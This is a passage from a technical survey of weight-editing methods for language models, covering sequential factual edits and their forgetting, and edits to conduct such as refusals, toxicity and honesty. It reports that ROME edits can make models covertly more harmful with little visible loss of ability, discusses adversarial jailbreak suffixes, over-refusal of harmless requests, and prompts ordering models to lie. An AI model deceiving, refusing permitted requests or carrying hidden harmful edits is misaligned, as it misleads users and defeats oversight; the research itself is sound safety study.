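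Passing such a test gives limited assurance. If an edit breaks a fraction f of a population of prompts, a random sample of n prompts contains no failures with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If ten neighbouring prompts show no errors, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts without an error. The calculation applies only to the population sampled, so 300 prompts about landmarks provide no assurance about people or software.

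In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to test edits without relying on a list of prompts. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, adds random noise to the embeddings of CounterFact prompts to produce 6,000 inputs that need not correspond to any text. It then compares the model's final internal state before and after editing, on a scale where 100 means no change in direction. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored 67.7, MEMIT 65.3 and ROME 54.1. ROME's efficacy in the same experiment was only 52.9%, so these models had probably been edited many times, and the scores are weak evidence about the effect of a single edit.

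A low score on EVK-Bench is also hard to interpret. Some of the noisy inputs lie so close to the edited subject that the model should treat them as that subject, so the edit should change their outputs too. The noise also spreads evenly in all directions, whereas real names differ from one another in particular directions.

No set of tests can establish that a rank-one edit has changed nothing else, because the edit affects almost every key at least slightly. Tests can show that the change is harmless for the prompts they include. For any other prompt, the editor has to rely on its resemblance to those that passed, but the damage can be uneven even among close neighbours, as it was when the sheep disappeared along with the goats.

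## Making many edits to one model

People who maintain a model usually need to change more than one fact, and new changes keep coming up. *Sequential editing* applies edits to the same model one after another, or batch after batch. A method that works well for a single edit can still ruin the model after a few thousand.

### Why small errors accumulate

In ROME and MEMIT, each new edit starts from the matrix W produced by the previous edit and preserves that matrix's outputs, including any errors in them. Neither formula refers to the original weights, so no term limits the total change across edits.

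Write D = ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_T for the total change after T edits. The squared change in the old outputs is then

tr(D C Dᵀ) = Σₛ Σₜ tr(ΔWₛ C ΔWₜᵀ).

Each edit keeps its own term (s = t) small but does not constrain the cross terms (s ≠ t). Suppose each of T edits alone would produce a squared change of e in the old outputs. The total is Te if the cross terms are zero and T²e if all the edits change the outputs in the same direction. For 1,000 edits, these totals are 1,000e and 1,000,000e.

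The stored statistics can also go out of date. With ROME, the keys for a given text are computed before the edited matrix acts on them, so C stays correct for the sampled text. MEMIT changes several layers, and on GPT-J each change to layer 3 alters the keys at layers 4 to 8. The C for those layers still describes the original model, as do the tracing results used to choose which layers to edit.

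Earlier edits have no special protection either, as the two-dimensional example shows. ROME's edit changed W from (1, 0) to (1.4, 1.6), so that the key (1, 1) gives 3. It also raised the output for another landmark, with key (0, 1), from 0 to 1.6. If a second edit returns that output to 0 using the same C = diag(4, 1), the update is (0, −1.6) and the new matrix is (1.4, 0). The output for (1, 1) then falls from 3 to 1.4, which undoes 80% of the first edit's increase. Each edit was optimal for its own objective, but solving for both requests together would have given (3, 0), which satisfies both.

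### Forgetting under ROME and MEMIT

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured this on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact, with no repeated subjects, and edited one fact at a time. As they went, they checked whether new edits worked, whether earlier edits still held, and how well the model did on four language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

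Models edited repeatedly with ROME declined in two phases. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but specificity fell steadily, some earlier edits disappeared, and scores on the language tasks slipped. Then, after about 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit disabled the model. The model lost most of its earlier edits, failed at all four tasks and became increasingly hard to edit. These disabling edits left the layer's weights about 400 times as far from the original as normal edits did. Gupta and colleagues report the same two phases for MEMIT. Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes caused no sudden collapse, but earlier edits were lost much faster.

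These results are partly out of date. The unstable denominator in ROME's released code produces this kind of oversized update, so it probably caused many of the sudden collapses. Correcting the code does not remove the cross terms, which can still cause gradual forgetting. AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the outputs for earlier edits, and Fang and colleagues reported stable results with it for up to 3,000 edits.

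### AlphaEdit at 2,000 to 10,000 edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026) reran the official code, tested the method on five newer models, and continued to 10,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows its results after 2,000 CounterFact edits.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 96.1% | 83.4% | 75.7% |
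| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 93.4% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.7% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8% | 88.8% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.3% | 48.2% | 86.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 48.9% | 50.0% | 54.5% | 49.7% |

The first three rows closely match Fang and colleagues' published figures, including the loss of specificity. On Llama 3 8B the edits work almost every time, but the score for neighbouring facts drops by 20 points, and this happens well within the range where the method counts as stable. The loss does not appear on zsRE, which uses random facts to test specificity. The score there rose slightly, from 31.9% to 32.9%.

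AlphaEdit fails on Gemma 2 because it assumes that adding a residual to W k moves the hidden state by the same amount. Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's output, rescaling it according to its size, before adding it to the hidden state, so the edit misses its target. If ΔW k is exactly zero, the normalised output does not change, so normalisation does not undermine the null-space guarantee, although the study suggests it does.

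The Phi-3 result is hard to interpret because the model's scores were close to chance before any edit. The unedited model gave "Berlin" a slightly higher probability than "Paris" as the capital of France, although it wrote fluent and accurate text. The study suggests that Phi-3's merged weight matrices may be the cause, but it could also be the prompt format.

The study's editing scores are erratic beyond 3,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was 48–49% on all four models tested, about what guessing would give. After 10,000, it was still about 48% on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, but 69.4% on Llama 3 8B and 97.8% on GPT-J. The additional 5,000 edits probably did not repair GPT-J. An evaluation error at 5,000 edits, which the study does not rule out, is more likely, because GPT-J did about as well on general tasks then as it had after 4,000.

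The results for Llama 3 8B are clearer on the tests of general ability. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. BoolQ contains yes-or-no reading questions, and SST tests sentiment classification. XSTest mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Edits to Llama 3 8B | MMLU | BoolQ | SST | XSTest |
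|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

General ability holds up to about 3,000 edits, slips by 5,000 and then falls quickly. Refusal behaviour worsens earlier. The XSTest score drops from 0.84 to 0.72 after 2,000 edits, then recovers before collapsing to 0.33. If the study averages F1 over the two kinds of prompt, a model would score 0.33 on a balanced test by refusing either every prompt or none, and the table doesn't show which the edited model does. The other three models scored only 0.39–0.42 before editing, so they provide little evidence about how editing affects refusals.

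Making 3,000 edits is not safe for every model. On Llama 3.2 3B, the first 1,000 edits reduced the MMLU score from 0.54 to 0.16. Efficacy was still 97.5% after 2,000 edits, so testing only the edited facts would have missed the drop in MMLU.

The edited models' text may be worse than any of these scores suggest. The study found that it was incoherent even when efficacy, generalisation and specificity matched the published values. A bug in the released text-generation code caused the same problem in unedited models. Fixing the bug did not help the edited models, and the study could not determine whether the remaining fault lay in the code or in the edits.

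### Knowledge leakage and BetaEdit

In theory, AlphaEdit leaves the old outputs unchanged however many edits follow. Liu and colleagues, who developed BetaEdit, use the term *knowledge leakage* for the actual change:

L = ‖(W + D)K₀ − WK₀‖.

AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate because it depends on an eigenvalue cut-off τ. Over a sequence of edits, L² can be as large as τ‖D‖², so this limit rises as the total change D grows.

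One way to slow the growth of D is a *history-aware* edit, which adds the keys of all earlier edits to the preservation term. For MEMIT with one fact at a time, the update at step t is

ΔWₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + Σₛ﹤ₜ kₛkₛᵀ + λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

where rₜ is the residual and λ₁ is the weight on ordinary text. In the two-dimensional example, adding the first edit's key to C before the second ROME edit leaves the output for (1, 1) at 1.72 instead of 1.4. Adding 16 copies of it leaves the output at 2.68, close to the requested 3.

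The sum over earlier keys protects earlier edits. It also helps general ability, apparently by limiting the total change. Liu and colleagues prove that the total change is smaller with the sum than with separate edits, provided that no two updates oppose each other. Without the sum, edits with overlapping keys keep adding to the same directions. Doubling the weight on ordinary text or adding the keys of randomly chosen subjects also slowed the growth of D, but both made edits less successful.

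AlphaEdit's formula for sequences already takes earlier edits into account. BetaEdit restores the penalty on K₀ and, every 1,000 edits, recomputes the projection so that it also protects the keys of earlier edits. Liu and colleagues tested BetaEdit one edit at a time, making 10,000 separate updates, compared with 100 in the reproduction study. They counted an edit as successful only if the model ranked the new answer first.

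On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's efficacy was zero after 5,000 CounterFact edits. History-aware MEMIT's was 87.1% after 5,000 edits and zero after 10,000. BetaEdit's was 89.0% after 5,000 and 73.2% after 10,000, when the model still scored 57.4% on MMLU. Removing either the penalty on K₀ or the updated projection from BetaEdit reduced efficacy on this model to zero by 5,000 edits. GPT-J still worked after 10,000 edits without them.

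Even with BetaEdit, 10,000 edits cut accuracy on neighbouring facts from 21.8% to 10.2% for Llama 3 and from 14.0% to 3.8% for Qwen3-4B. MMLU scores barely reflect this drop.

The method also relies on each edit having its own subject. When Liu and colleagues used the key at the last token of the prompt, history-aware edits to Llama 3 had an efficacy of 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. The last token is often a common word such as "is", so different edits have nearly the same key. Several edits about the same subject cause a similar conflict.

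### One objective for the whole sequence

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, write down the objective that sequential editing had lacked. Their method, RLSEdit, uses recursive least squares, a standard technique for updating a fit as data arrive. After t batches, the matrix W should minimise

Σᵢ ‖WKᵢ − Vᵢ‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖(W − W₀)K₀‖².

W₀ is the original matrix, and the sum runs over all batches so far. The second term limits the total change in the weights, and the third limits the total change in the outputs for ordinary text. Both terms compare W with W₀ instead of the latest edited version.

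The editor does not have to solve the whole problem again for each batch. Let

Sₜ = λ²I + μ²K₀K₀ᵀ + Σᵢ KᵢKᵢᵀ.

The normal equations for consecutive batches differ only in the terms from the new batch, and subtracting one set from the other gives

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (Vₜ − Wₜ₋₁Kₜ)KₜᵀSₜ⁻¹.

RLSEdit stores the inverse of Sₜ and updates it for each batch by solving a small system, so the computation per batch does not grow with the number of earlier edits.

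If λ is zero, this is the history-aware MEMIT formula, with μ² as the weight on ordinary text. Penalising changes to earlier outputs one step at a time therefore already minimises the cumulative objective. If μ is zero instead, the result is AlphaEdit's sequential formula without its projection. Since AlphaEdit's default projection removes almost nothing on Llama 3, RLSEdit's main addition there is the penalty on K₀, which BetaEdit also restores. The equivalence holds for one matrix with fixed keys, but when a method edits several layers, changes to lower layers make the stored keys in higher layers inaccurate.

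Wang and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, and scored them by comparing two probabilities.

| 10,000 edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 58.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, RLSEdit | 89.9% | 72.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | 94.1% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RLSEdit | 94.5% | 68.6% | 73.4% |

The AlphaEdit scores on Llama 3 are within three points of the reproduction study's for the same number of edits, which makes that study's figures for 10,000 edits more credible. RLSEdit is much better on Llama 3 but has no clear advantage on Qwen2.5. It also retains old edits less well than new ones. On Llama 3, only 71.2% of the first 500 edits held at the end, against 81.3% of the first 4,000. RLSEdit's specificity of 60.6% is far below the 89.5% that the reproduction study measured for unedited Llama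 3.

Under this objective, preservation weakens as edits accumulate, because each batch adds a term to the first sum while λ and μ stay the same. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a steady stream of edits, the matrix approaches the best fit to the edits alone. To keep the balance constant, the editor has to raise λ² and μ² in proportion to the number of edits, which makes each edit fit less closely.

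### Lifelong normalisation

In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) study methods that handle far longer sequences of edits. They noticed that two of these methods, UltraEdit and RLEdit, share a step they call *lifelong normalisation*, and built a new editor, StableEdit, around it.

StableEdit needs no search for a target value. One backward pass through the model gives v, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, which indicates how that output should change to make the new answer more likely. The method then normalises v using statistics from all edits so far. In the simplest version,

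ṽ = (v − m)/σ,

where m and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of each entry. After a batch of n edits with mean v̄, the running mean becomes m + (n/N)(v̄ − m), where N is the total number of edits. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on size, then gives the update:

ΔW = VHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The columns of H are the keys, and the columns of V are scaled copies of −ṽ. StableEdit also accounts for correlations between the entries of v and starts with a small warm-up set of edits to get reliable statistics.

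This formula contains neither C nor the keys of earlier edits, and preserves other outputs only by keeping each update small. Subtracting m can still limit the total change, because it removes the component that all the edits share. Otherwise, that component would accumulate with each edit and bring the total closer to T²e than to Te. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected size of each update stays bounded and that updates for unrelated edits approach right angles to each other.

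The proof assumes that edits come from a fixed distribution and that the gradient statistics change less and less as editing continues. To support the second assumption, Ma and colleagues show that their running estimates stabilize. But a running average over all past edits stabilizes anyway, because each new batch counts for less. Their measurements of the updates themselves are better evidence. On GPT-J, the cosine similarity between consecutive updates stayed close to zero.

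On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, StableEdit's efficacy fell from 81.2% after about 17,000 edits from WikiBigEdit to 72.4% after 500,000, and its generalisation fell from 76.0% to 66.9%. Ma and colleagues also ran sequences of two million edits on another dataset. StableEdit took 0.10 seconds per edit on Llama 3, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit.

Specificity is harder to judge in these experiments. It was 38.9% in the unedited model and 53.8% after 500,000 edits, but edits that left unrelated answers alone would not have changed it. The model probably learned something general about answering this kind of question, which is useful but still means that unrelated answers changed. The main experiments also did not use CounterFact's closely related subjects, where other methods show their largest losses.

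The test without normalisation is also weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that StableEdit needs normalisation to make edits at all, but not that normalisation protects the model from damage. When Ma and colleagues removed the normalisation step on Mistral 7B, efficacy fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which they describe as a collapse. But the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and its other scores were nearly the same as the edited model's. The edits had stopped having an effect, probably because the raw gradients were too small for the chosen step size.

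### Whether local edits have an inherent limit

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that editing weights has limits that better formulas will not remove. They start from the hidden representations that a layer produces for n inputs. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions u_k in this space and a singular value σ_k for each, so that the typical size of the representations along u_k is σ_k/√n. If an edit changes a representation by c_k along u_k, the change relative to that size is

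R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k.

R_k can be very large where σ_k is tiny. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was about 4,900 and the smallest about 0.00004. If T edits push the same way along direction k, R_k grows in proportion to T. Ren and colleagues call the concentration of representations in a few directions *dimensional collapse*. They argue that edits distort the weak directions and that the damage eventually spreads through later layers.

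The formula for R_k is correct, but it does not show that the distortion matters, because it compares a change with how much the model uses a direction, not with how strongly later layers respond to that direction. A large relative change is harmless if the direction has no effect on later layers. The smallest singular values may also be partly rounding error, because the ratio of largest to smallest is near the limit of single-precision arithmetic. The argument also applies to any change in the weights, including fine-tuning, and not just to local edits.

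Ren and colleagues tested whether larger R_k values go with worse results during sequential editing. The rank correlation between R_k and efficacy was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. Both R_k and the damage tend to grow with the number of edits, so a strong correlation would appear even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, none of the four correlations was statistically significant. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis and did not test BetaEdit, RLSEdit or StableEdit. StableEdit's nearly perpendicular updates also do not meet the condition for growth in proportion to T.

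Their practical comparison is stronger. They let each edited model answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after a full sequence of zsRE edits, AlphaEdit got 69.5% of the edited facts right but only 8.6% of the questions that depended on them. They also tested SCR, which stores new facts as text and adds relevant ones to the prompt instead of changing the weights. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, SCR scored 90% on edited facts and 45.3% on dependent questions after the sequence, while AlphaEdit scored 46% and 7.6%. SCR left the score on unrelated questions at 15.5%, and AlphaEdit reduced it to 8%. But retrieval slows every answer, while editing the weights does not.

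Linear algebra alone gives a simpler limit on the number of exact edits. The edited matrix in Llama 3 8B takes keys with 14,336 entries, so at most 14,336 keys can be linearly independent. After that many independent edits, every new key is a linear combination of earlier ones, so the earlier targets already determine its output. No formula can then add an arbitrary new fact to that matrix while keeping all the old ones exactly. The model also uses some of the same directions for ordinary text, so the practical limit for exact edits is lower. Spreading edits over several layers raises the limit. An approximate fit can go past it, as StableEdit does at 500,000 edits, but more than a quarter of the requested answers are then wrong.

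## Editing conduct: toxicity, ethics and honesty

ROME can make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris because the request has a subject, and the last token of the subject's name supplies the key. A rule such as "do not deceive" has no subject. It should hold for a question about Seattle, a tax return or a bug in a program, and no particular word signals when a model might break it. It also has no single target value, because the honest answer depends on the question. The edit must also preserve harmless replies that use much the same words as harmful ones.

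One way to edit conduct is to treat the description of an action as if it were a name and edit it like a fact. Other methods do without a key and compare good and bad responses, or good and bad instructions, to decide which weights to change. The choice of method determines which situations the edit affects.

### Treating an action as the subject

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) introduces about 1,200 moral edits in the format of CounterFact. Each consists of an action, a verb phrase and a judgement. The edits replace common judgements with odd ones, because models already give the common ones. For example, the usual completion of "Stealing from a store is seen as" is "criminal activity", and the edit changes it to "social rebellion". GPT-4 wrote the entries, 300 for each of four ethical theories, which judge actions by rules (deontology), consequences (utilitarianism), character (virtue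 ethics) or attention to other people's needs (care ethics).

The key comes from the last token of the action phrase, here "store". Ripa and Davies then reworded either the verb phrase ("is considered") or the action ("Shoplifting from a retail outlet"), with ten versions of each. They compared ROME with fine-tuning, LoRA, and two methods that don't change the model's weights. SERAC sends relevant prompts to a second model, and IKE adds examples of the edit to the prompt.

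| Method on GPT-2 XL | Edit prompt | Verb phrase reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 18% | 16% |
| ROME | 100% | 79% | 27% |
| SERAC | 100% | 73% | 75% |
| IKE | 100% | 57% | 81% |
| LoRA | 100% | 93% | 86% |

ROME's drop from 79% to 27% results from the key's position. The verb phrase comes after the key and cannot affect it, but rewording the action produces a new key. This problem is rare for factual edits because most questions about the Space Needle contain its name, while a theft can easily be described without the words "stealing from a store".

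ROME's edits held somewhat better in a larger model. On a smaller set of 120 broad actions, they held for 47% of reworded actions in Llama-2-7B and 30% in GPT-2 XL. MEMIT, with 300 edits in one batch, had the same weakness as ROME. Its edits held 93% of the time on the edit prompt, 80% with a new verb phrase and 26% with a new action.

The test of neighbouring judgements is much weaker, as Ripa and Davies acknowledge. Their first measure gave every method the same score, so they switched to the change in a judgement's probability, which averaged 0.0004 after ROME. This small average is weak evidence that the edit preserved neighbouring judgements, because a judgement that had almost no probability before the edit can lose very little. For care ethics, the unedited model gave the usual and the odd judgement nearly equal probabilities, and every method's score rounds to zero.

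This benchmark tests how a model completes a sentence about theft, so even a perfect result would not establish whether the model would help someone steal.

### From one scenario to others

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, come closer to studying conduct by asking a model what it would do. Their approach, Behavior Editing, either treats a scenario as the subject of the edit and changes the behaviour that follows, or treats a behaviour as the subject and changes the moral judgement about it.

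The benchmark BehaviorBench has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday manners to dilemmas such as a family's request that a doctor end a patient's life. In one scenario, a student discusses a group project with the other members. The good action is to give them credit, and the bad one is to exaggerate one's own contribution. GPT-4.1 shortened this scenario to "discussing group project contributions" and wrote a question containing that exact phrase, so that the phrase can serve as the subject of the edit: "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?"

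Huang and colleagues edited the weights of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3. ROME and a form of fine-tuning most reliably changed the response to the edited scenario, and both could make the model either more considerate or more harmful. Stating the desired behaviour in the prompt was less reliable, especially when that behaviour was harmful. Prompting was also the only method they could try on proprietary models. Newer proprietary models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 and o3, resisted harmful instructions better than their predecessors.

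A single edit often changed the model's answers on other scenarios too, so one harmful edit could lower the share of morally correct answers across a dataset. Answers about justice and virtue shifted most, and answers about duties shifted least.

Huang and colleagues define the goal of Behavior Editing as changing the model's behaviour in the chosen scenarios while leaving its output for every other input the same, so a broad moral shift is a failure of specificity even when it is welcome. ROME's objective contains no term for how far the shift should go or in which direction, so an editor would have to find out by testing. On questions with two options, a score can also fall because the edited model has started to pick the same letter each time.

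Huang and colleagues add that harmful edits would be hard to notice, because general ability barely changed. After a harmful ROME edit to Llama 3 8B, accuracy went from 62.2% to 61.8% on BoolQ and stayed at 99.6% on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is hard to believe, because Ikram and colleagues measured 73.5% for the same unedited model. The version of the test that Huang and colleagues used was probably too lenient to reveal much damage.

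### Removing a direction from the output

ProFS, a method from 2024 for making models less toxic, needs no subject. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, describe how it works. The editor collects pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, runs them through the model, and averages the hidden states over each sentence. A singular value decomposition of the centred differences between the two sides gives the main directions in which they differ. These directions, perpendicular and of length one, become the columns of a matrix V. (In ROME's formulas, V held the target values.) The method then computes

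P = I − VVᵀ, and W′ = PW

for the output matrices of selected MLPs.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let the first output be the toxic direction, so that V = (1, 0)ᵀ and P = diag(0, 1). The edit changes the output for the input (1, 1) from (3, 4) to (0, 4). After the edit, the first output is zero for every input.

AlphaEdit also uses a projection, but applies it to the input side of the update to decide which keys an edit may touch. ProFS applies its projection to the output side of the whole matrix, so every key is affected. A short derivation shows what this means for preservation. Suppose an editor wanted the change ΔW that removes the toxic directions while disturbing ordinary outputs least:

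minimise ½ tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) subject to Vᵀ(W + ΔW) = 0.

Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW C = VΛ, and therefore ΔW = VΛC⁻¹. The condition requires ΛC⁻¹ = −VᵀW, which leaves

ΔW = −VVᵀW.

This is exactly the ProFS edit, and C no longer appears in it. The weighting of the inputs cancels here, whereas Kwon and colleagues showed that a weighting of the output directions cancels for factual edits with exact targets. The choice of text to preserve therefore has no effect, and the result depends only on which directions go into V and which layers the editor changes.

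Harmless text that uses one of those directions, such as an angry character's dialogue in a novel, loses that component too. The attention blocks and unedited MLPs can still write in the toxic directions, so some of the removed signal can return. According to Si and colleagues' survey, the tests of ProFS covered one safety dataset and small models, and didn't measure resistance to attack or how much compute the method needs.

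### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Activation steering often takes its vector from a similar contrast. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use such a vector to compute weight changes instead. To strengthen refusals, they record the outputs of each attention and MLP block while the model refuses harmful requests and while it answers ordinary questions. The difference between the block's average outputs in the two cases is its steering vector v.

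The method then edits individual attention heads and MLP neurons. Each gets a rank-one update,

ΔW = λ v̂ b̂ᵀ, with v̂ = v/‖v‖ and b̂ = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖.

The output can move only along v̂. The vector b̂ decides which inputs trigger the movement, the job that C⁻¹k∗ does in ROME. Sun and colleagues choose it so that the change is largest on the inputs for which the component already writes most strongly along v. Substituting b̂ into the formula makes this clearer. If the component's old output is o, its new output is

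o + (λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖) (v̂ᵀo) v̂.

Steer2Edit multiplies the part of a component's output that lies along v̂ by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖ and leaves the rest unchanged. If that factor is zero, the result is ProFS with a single direction. If a head writes nothing along the refusal direction for some request, the edit adds nothing there. Steer2Edit can therefore strengthen or weaken an existing tendency, but it gives a component no new ability to recognise harm.

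The strength λ depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

The formula solves a small optimisation problem that rewards agreement with v and penalises the size and number of edits. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, typical values for the attention heads of LLaMA-2-7B, a head with g = 0.3 gets λ = 3.5, and any head with |g| below 0.16 stays unchanged. The objective doesn't determine ρ or α. Sun and colleagues start with 125 combinations, discard those that make the model produce incoherent text on 20 simple prompts, and refine the search on held-out data.

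The refusal test used harmful requests from AdvBench, each with added text that an attacker had optimised to get past the model's safeguards. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Utility is the average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. The last column comes from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Refuses harmful requests under attack | Utility | Refuses harmless requests |
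|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.9% | 35.5% | 60.1% |
| AlphaEdit, adapted | 50.3% | 35.0% | – |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 60.5% | – | 65.8% |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 80.1% | – | 76.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% | 66.4% |

Steer2Edit produces far more wanted refusals than steering does, at a similar rate of unwanted refusals. It also lowers utility by 7.5 points, with losses on all three kinds of question.

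The loss of general performance varies widely between models. On LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, refusals under attack rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also processes images, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and average utility fell by only 0.6 points. Sun and colleagues took the steering vectors and the test requests from separate parts of AdvBench, so the results are weaker evidence for kinds of harm that AdvBench does not contain.

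The method also raised the share of TruthfulQA questions on which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct preferred a true answer to a plausible false one, from 40.3% to 53.1%, while utility fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. TruthfulQA's questions cover popular misconceptions, so the benchmark tests whether a model avoids common false answers more than whether it is willing to deceive.

The adapted version of AlphaEdit is the most direct attempt to apply factual editing methods to conduct. The edited keys came from harmful prompts, the target values from refusals, and the keys to preserve from ordinary prompts. The edit changed the refusal rate by 0.4 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak result to the null-space constraint in one place and to the restriction to a single MLP layer in another. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it includes no version without the constraint and none that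 edits several layers. Their other edits suggest that the choice of layer and component matters, since the successful changes for refusal and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, which ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit do not edit.

Changing nearly every component a little was no better. When Sun and colleagues did this by setting α to zero, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refused 0.05% of the attacks and its accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 0.5%.

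### Weight edits, steering and prompts side by side

Si and colleagues compared eight ways of changing a model's conduct without training, on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They did not test weight edits, which they regard as mainly a tool for filtering toxic text, and their survey of 27 papers does not include Steer2Edit. No common test therefore ranks ProFS against Steer2Edit, but the eight methods are alternatives to both.

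| | System prompt | Activation steering | ProFS | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input | Hidden states, while the model runs | Selected MLP output matrices | Attention heads and MLP neurons |
| When it acts | In every conversation that includes it | Usually at every token | Whenever an edited MLP writes along V | Whenever an edited component writes along v |
| Extra work per answer | More tokens to read | A change to the activations | None | None |
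| Access needed | The prompt | Hidden states | Weights | Weights |

A system prompt is a strong alternative to weight edits. On Mistral-7B, the safety prompt that Meta published with Llama 2 raised refusals on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 67.5% to 90.0%, and reduced the success rate of one optimised attack from 78% to 10%. But refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 9% to 23%, and accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 86.7% to 76.8%.

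Steering with a refusal vector raised refusals on the same model only to 75.0%, and the model's score for open-ended answers fell from 8.2 to 5.6 out of 10. On LLaMA3-8B, the same kind of steering made refusals slightly less common. Si and colleagues found that no single method, and none of the eight combinations they tried, improved safety, truthfulness and bias together, and that settings often failed to carry over from one model to another. ProFS and Steer2Edit start from the same kind of contrast between good and bad examples, so anyone using them should expect to retune for each model.

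### Rescaling weights to resist orders to lie

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (October 2026), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues use neither a key nor a target value. They look for weights that are unusually active when someone orders the model to say something false. Their method still has an explicit formula, but it doesn't solve a least-squares problem.

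It starts with 25 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", or with a set of true and false statements. One version of each prompt asks for a false answer and the other for a true one. For each entry j of a matrix's input, the method measures the average activity under both instructions, nⱼ(false) and nⱼ(true), and computes

cⱼ = nⱼ(false) − nⱼ(true)/r.

With r = 0.37, cⱼ is positive only if the input is at least 2.7 times as active under the order to give a false answer. Each weight then gets the score |Wᵢⱼ|cⱼ, and the method selects the top 4% in every attention and MLP matrix. Writing M for a matrix with ones at the selected weights and zeros elsewhere, the edit is

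W′ = W ⊙ (1 + αM).

Here α is negative. A value of −0.5 halves the selected weights, −1 deletes them, and −1.25 reverses their signs and shrinks them to a quarter of their size. Only between 0.1% and 0.8% of the weights have a positive score, and editing those alone worked as well as editing all of the selected 4%.

The main tests used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the first test, LIARS' BENCH, a system prompt tells the model to deceive the user about a fact. In the second, AI Liar, the model gets general-knowledge questions with an instruction to lie. An answer counts as honest if it matches the unedited model's answer when asked plainly, and questions that the model gets wrong when asked plainly are excluded. The "prompt" columns show results for the unedited model with an instruction to always be truthful.

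| Honest answers | LIARS' BENCH, no edit | Prompt | Edit | AI Liar, no edit | Prompt | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0% | 66.7% | 87.7% | 27.7% | 26.6% | 90.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 47.8% | 50.9% | 78.5% |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9% | 81.9% | 90.8% | 73.3% | 75.2% | 79.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 51.1% | 69.1% | 72.5% | 65.1% | 68.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% | 92.7% | 94.4% | 66.5% | 60.7% | 81.7% |
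| Published average | 63.0% | 77.4% | 84.9% | 54.5% | 53.8% | 79.4% |

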